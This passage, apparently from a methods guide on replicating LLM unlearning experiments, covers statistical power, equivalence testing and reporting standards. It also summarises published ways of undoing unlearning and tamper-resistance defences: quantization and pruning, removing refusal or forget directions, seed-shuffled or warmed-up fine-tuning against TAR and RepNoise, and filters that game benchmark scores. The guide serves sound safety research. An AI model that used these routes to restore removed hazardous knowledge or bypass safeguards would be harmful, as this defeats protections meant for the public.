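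Most readers would take a drop of 1.5 points, compared with 30 in the original, as a failed replication, even though the comparison is accurate. Repeating the unlearning with more seeds would not reduce the noise from the choice of questions. Detecting a 2.5-point drop 80% of the time would take about 2,500 questions, roughly twice as many as WMDP has on biology.

Some outcomes would still be informative. If the small model scored 33% after unlearning, the 5-point rise would be about four standard errors in the paired test, which would be good evidence that the method did not lower accuracy on this model.

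### Testing whether two results are the same

"No significant difference" is weak support for "the same", because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. To claim that two results are the same, the researcher needs an equivalence test:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
2. Test whether the true difference is above the negative margin, and separately whether it is below the positive one, each at the 0.05 level.
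3. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

This amounts to checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margins.

Take two models that answer the 1,273 biology questions, with a margin of 2 points. If exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions, the 90% interval extends 2.1 points to either side of the measured difference. The test then cannot show equivalence even if both models get exactly the same score. If they disagree on only 10% of the questions, the interval extends 1.5 points, and a measured difference of 0.4 points would pass. For two models that are truly equal, an 80% chance of passing requires

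questions needed ≈ 8.6 × (share of questions that exactly one model gets right) / margin²

With 20% disagreement and a margin of 0.02, this gives 4,300 questions.

The margin must be small compared with the usable range. Setting a 5-point margin for the model that starts at 28% would mean deciding in advance that losing all of its knowledge is too small a change to matter. A margin equal to a tenth of the usable range, or to the typical difference between retain-only models trained with different seeds, is easier to defend.

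The same reasoning applies when comparing the sizes of two effects. Suppose the second researcher switches to a model that starts at 50% and falls to 32%. The method has removed 72% of this model's usable range, compared with 84% for Zephyr-7B. The difference of 12 points is not significant, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 25, but the effect on the new model could still be weaker by a quarter of the usable range. The researcher can say that the method removed most of the measured knowledge from both models, but not that it removed the same share.

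Judging whether a replication failed also requires testing the difference between the original drop and the new one. It is not enough that the original drop was significant and the new one was not.

### Matching numbers and shared errors

Even matching the numbers can be hard on a small model. In *Project Write Up*, Sam Pease describes trying to repeat the fine-tuning that produced OpenUnlearning's TOFU model, which uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In early attempts, forget quality varied wildly between runs with nominally identical settings. The best settings came closer:

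| Score on the forget set | Pease's model | Released model | Retain-only model | Shortfall as a share of the usable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.838 | 0.881 | 0.116 | 6% |
| Extraction strength | 0.573 | 0.705 | 0.059 | 20% |

Whether this counts as a match depends on how much the scores vary between seeds, and Pease gives no figure for that. Pease calls the values reasonably close and sensibly used the released models for the later unlearning experiments.

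Some results match across papers because one paper copied them from another. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports new runs of RMU on Zephyr-7B but, as it openly states, takes its results for LLMU, SCRUB and SSD from earlier work. Its SSD figure matches the earlier one exactly, but this is not a reproduction because SSD was not run again.

Numbers can also match because both experiments contain the same error. Lanyon and colleagues found one in the reference code for SSD (selective synaptic dampening), which shrinks weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. The method is supposed to measure how much a weight matters by

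importance = average over all examples of (gradient)²

where the gradient is the rate at which the loss on one example changes as the weight changes. The code instead averaged the gradients within each batch and then squared the average. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3, the weight's importance should be 9, but the code would give 0. The result also depended on which examples happened to share a batch, so a method without any randomness of its own gave different results with different seeds. Another researcher could have rerun this code, matched the published numbers and never noticed the problem.

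Lanyon and colleagues corrected the calculation and compared the two versions on image classifiers made to forget a whole class of pictures. They report that the correction made results more stable across starting models and closer to those from retraining. Their table only partly supports this. Across starting models, the standard deviation of SSD's retain accuracy fell slightly, from 11.0 to 9.6 points, but that of its forget accuracy rose from 0.3 to 21.3 points.

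The likely reason is that they kept the old settings. Gradients from many different classes cancel out more than gradients from a single class, so the faulty average probably understated how much weights mattered to the retain set, and the code shrank more weights than it should have. Settings that worked with that error may be too gentle without it. Lanyon and colleagues say that the corrected method still needs tuning, which they considered beyond the scope of their work. Until someone tunes it, poor results from the corrected version are weak evidence against SSD itself.

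### The same effect in a new setting

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reported that storing an unlearned model's weights in 4 bits brought back much of the forgotten knowledge, in experiments with Llama-2-7B and MUSE. Two informal projects later tested for the same effect on TOFU and came to opposite conclusions.

In one, a first-time researcher used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and concluded that the knowledge returned under both quantization and pruning, which sets a model's smallest weights to zero. The other, *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning?*, used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found little recovery. Both measured the average probability of the correct answers. The table shows how much of the gap between the unlearned model and the model trained on everything came back after compression:

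| Unlearning method and compression | 8-billion-parameter model | 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 4-bit | 67% | Left out |
| RMU, 4-bit | 63% | Left out |
| NPO, 4-bit | Not tested | 22% |
| NPO, 20% of weights pruned | Not tested | 42% |
| SimNPO, 4-bit | 13% | 3% or less |
| SimNPO, 30% of weights pruned | 94% | 3% or less |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of methods. The project on the smaller model left out gradient difference and RMU, the two methods with the most recovery after 4-bit quantization on the larger model. Gradient difference had barely made the smaller model forget anything, and RMU had either failed to make it forget or made it incoherent. The exclusion of RMU also depended on which settings were tried. Pease scanned six more settings for the same model and forget set and found an RMU version that forgot thoroughly and kept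 most of its utility.

The results for pruning after SimNPO do conflict. Model size could explain the difference, but so could the unlearning settings or chance. According to the smaller study, no experiment was repeated. The write-up of the larger one describes TOFU as having 450 fictitious authors instead of 200, so a reader would have to inspect its code to know which data it used.

In the smaller study, a manual reading of answers to 20 forget-set questions also found that neither compressed NPO model reproduced the forgotten facts. With no successes in 20, the Wilson interval still allows a true rate of up to 16%. Together, the two projects support the claim that compression can bring back suppressed answers on a second benchmark, but they do not support a general figure for how much comes back. Zhang and colleagues' result for a 7-billion-parameter model does not depend on results at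 1 billion parameters.

The direction of an effect can also change with the answer format. Feng and colleagues scored unlearned versions of one model in three ways on WMDP. RMU and NPO both lowered the model's success rate when it had to pick among the given options, but when it had to write the answer, RMU lowered the rate and NPO raised it. A replication of NPO could therefore confirm or contradict the original depending on the format, so the researcher should choose the format in advance.

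The size of RMU's effect depends on the retain set. Li and colleagues' version removed more than 80% of Zephyr-7B's usable range on both biology and cybersecurity. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* drew the retain set from the same field as the forget set. In that test, a variant called Adaptive RMU lowered the average WMDP score only from 54.7% to 43.5%, a loss of 38% of the usable range, and RMU lowered it even less. This result is compatible with the original one and shows that RMU has trouble separating dangerous from harmless material when the two are similar.

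Negative results can also be specific to their settings. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) offers an explanation for Deeb and Roger's finding that unlearned knowledge mostly returned after retraining on other facts. According to this paper, unlearning can stop being robust once it disrupts performance on the retain set by as little as 0.1%, and Deeb and Roger allowed 5%. The explanation is plausible, but the two percentages may not be comparable, because the paper describes the 5% as a change in loss, whereas Deeb and Roger limited the drop in accuracy. Their result still holds for unlearning with the amount of damage they allowed, but methods that do less damage need to be tested separately.

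### A null result that rules something out

Finding no effect can be informative if the experiment would have detected one. Another informal project is a good example, though it again used a model larger than the small ones considered here. The researcher tested whether unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct retained the answers to WMDP's biology questions but refused to give them. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, so removing that direction should restore any answers that refusal was blocking.

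In a version unlearned with a variant of RMU, removing the direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%. Accuracy on the biology questions did not rise, and the 95% interval excluded gains larger than 1.4 points.

Several features make this null result useful:

- The intervention worked, because the model stopped refusing.
- The score had room to rise, since the unlearned model was at about 34% and the original at 73%. A gain of 1.4 points would be less than 4% of that gap.
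- The test could detect recovery. When the researcher removed a different direction, based on how the activations of the original and unlearned models differed on forget-set text, accuracy rose to 57.9%.

We can conclude that refusal did not keep this model from answering, but not that the knowledge was gone, since removing the other direction brought much of it back. The researcher also tried five other unlearned versions but could not find a clean refusal direction in any of them, so the experiment cannot show whether refusal kept those models from answering.

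### When the numbers hold up and the conclusion fails

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two defences meant to survive further training by an attacker. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. TAR (tamper attack resistance) first unlearns dangerous knowledge and then trains the model to withstand fine-tuning. The tests used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

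The original code for RepNoise reproduced the published results, but it always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues then shuffled the examples and ran each attack with five seeds. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, but at two of the three learning rates the most successful attack run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

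TAR had a similar problem. The defended model started at about 25% on WMDP biology. The original paper reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. Those figures also lay within the range of five new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of the model before TAR. Luck with the questions cannot explain a rise of 35 points. An attacker can try several seeds and keep the best result, so the highest score is what matters for security.

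Other small changes also affected the results for TAR:

- Attacks became more reliable with a widely used training library in place of the original authors' own code.
- Raising the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, and then lowering it again, made the attack succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues found that the loss jumped sharply in the first steps of the original attacks, which suggests that TAR worked partly by making early training unstable.
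- Fine-tuning on the retain set, which should contain none of the dangerous knowledge, also restored much of the accuracy.
- An early version of the TAR model scored above 45% without any attack when the evaluators put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies.

The original papers stated some limits. The RepNoise paper said that high learning rates could break the defence, and neither paper claimed protection against anything other than fine-tuning. The TAR paper reported that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, largely broke its defence. But only 2 of the paper's 28 attacks used LoRA, and its main table gave an average over all 28.

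Qi and colleagues used only fine-tuning attacks and contacted both teams to check their implementations. At the TAR team's request, they ran most tests on a newer version of the model. That version no longer gave away answers in the chat format, but it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. The attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, and the TAR team had claimed resistance for up to 5,000, so the failures are hard to dismiss as outside the original claim.

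Pease found a similar gap between score and knowledge in a small model. After RMU, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct assigned an average probability of 0.001 to the correct answers about TOFU's forgotten authors, far below the retain-only model's 0.116. Pease then retrained the model on two of the 20 forgotten authors. The probability for the other 18 rose to 0.260, while the same training left the retain-only model at 0.092. A reproduction of only the 0.001 score would not have detected the remaining knowledge.

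Harmless changes to a benchmark can also reveal problems. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) put two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a remaining author. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both. In one example, a model using ECO, the prompt-corruption method by Liu and colleagues, answered both correctly, including the one it was supposed to have forgotten. More often, both methods treated the whole prompt as forbidden, which sharply lowered their scores on the questions about remaining authors.

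For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues took ordinary exam questions that a model should still be able to answer after unlearning and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology forget set. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on these questions. After RMU, accuracy fell by 28 points across all subjects, to near chance. On the standard test, unlearning had lowered accuracy by only about one point, so that test failed to detect most of the damage.

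They also built a filter that replaces any answer with a refusal if a forgotten author's name appears in the question or answer. It blocked every question in TOFU's 1% and 5% forget sets and 99.7% of the 10% set, without changing the model's weights. Anyone could reproduce those scores exactly, but the scores would not show that the model had lost any knowledge.

Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, warned that testing on it alone could give "a false sense of model safety", and Maini and colleagues, who created TOFU, wrote that it does not cover every unlearning scenario. Thaker and colleagues also criticise the classifier behind ECO, which recognised WMDP questions by a phrase that the test software had added. They note that this applies to the first version of the ECO paper, so anyone who reproduces a later version should test the classifier again before repeating the criticism.

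### Wording the result

The quoted sentences below are models for a paper's abstract, where readers are most likely to look for the conclusion.

| Evidence | The author may write | The author may not write |
|---|---|---|
| The original code gives scores within the normal variation between runs | "We reproduced the published scores." | "We confirmed that the method removes knowledge." |
| The model starts near chance and shows no significant drop | "This test could easily have missed complete removal, so it neither confirms nor refutes the original." | "The method does not work on small models." |
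| The score drops significantly in a new model, with a wide interval | "The effect has the same direction in this model, but its size is uncertain." | "The effect is as large as in the original." |
| The difference between two effects is not significant, and no equivalence test succeeded | "We did not detect a difference, but it could be as large as 25 points." | "The two effects are the same." |
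| An equivalence test succeeded with a margin fixed in advance | "The two models' scores differ by less than 2 points on this benchmark." | "The two models have the same knowledge." |
| An intervention that demonstrably worked had no effect, with a narrow interval | "In this model, the intervention raises accuracy by at most 1.4 points." | "The model no longer has the knowledge." |
| The forget score matches the retain-only model's, with no relearning test | "On these questions, the model scores like one that never learned the facts." | "The facts are gone from the weights." |
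| A defence fails under conditions that its authors had excluded | "The defence does not extend to these conditions." | "The original result was wrong." |

Other researchers can check the wording only if they have the underlying results. A reproduction should therefore publish:

- The scores of the untouched model and, if there is one, the retain-only model, so that readers can see how far the score could have moved.
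- Every training seed and unlearning seed, with the score from each run. An average can hide the one run in which an attack succeeded.
- The model's output on every question, including the probability of each option. Without these, nobody else can run a paired test or try another scoring rule.
- Failed runs and rejected settings, with the reason for rejecting each one. The two accounts of RMU on the 1-billion-parameter model are hard to reconcile without them.
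- The code version, the exact prompts and the rule for extracting answers from the model's replies.
- The equivalence margin and the planned tests, with proof of when the researcher fixed them.
- A mark beside every number copied from another paper.
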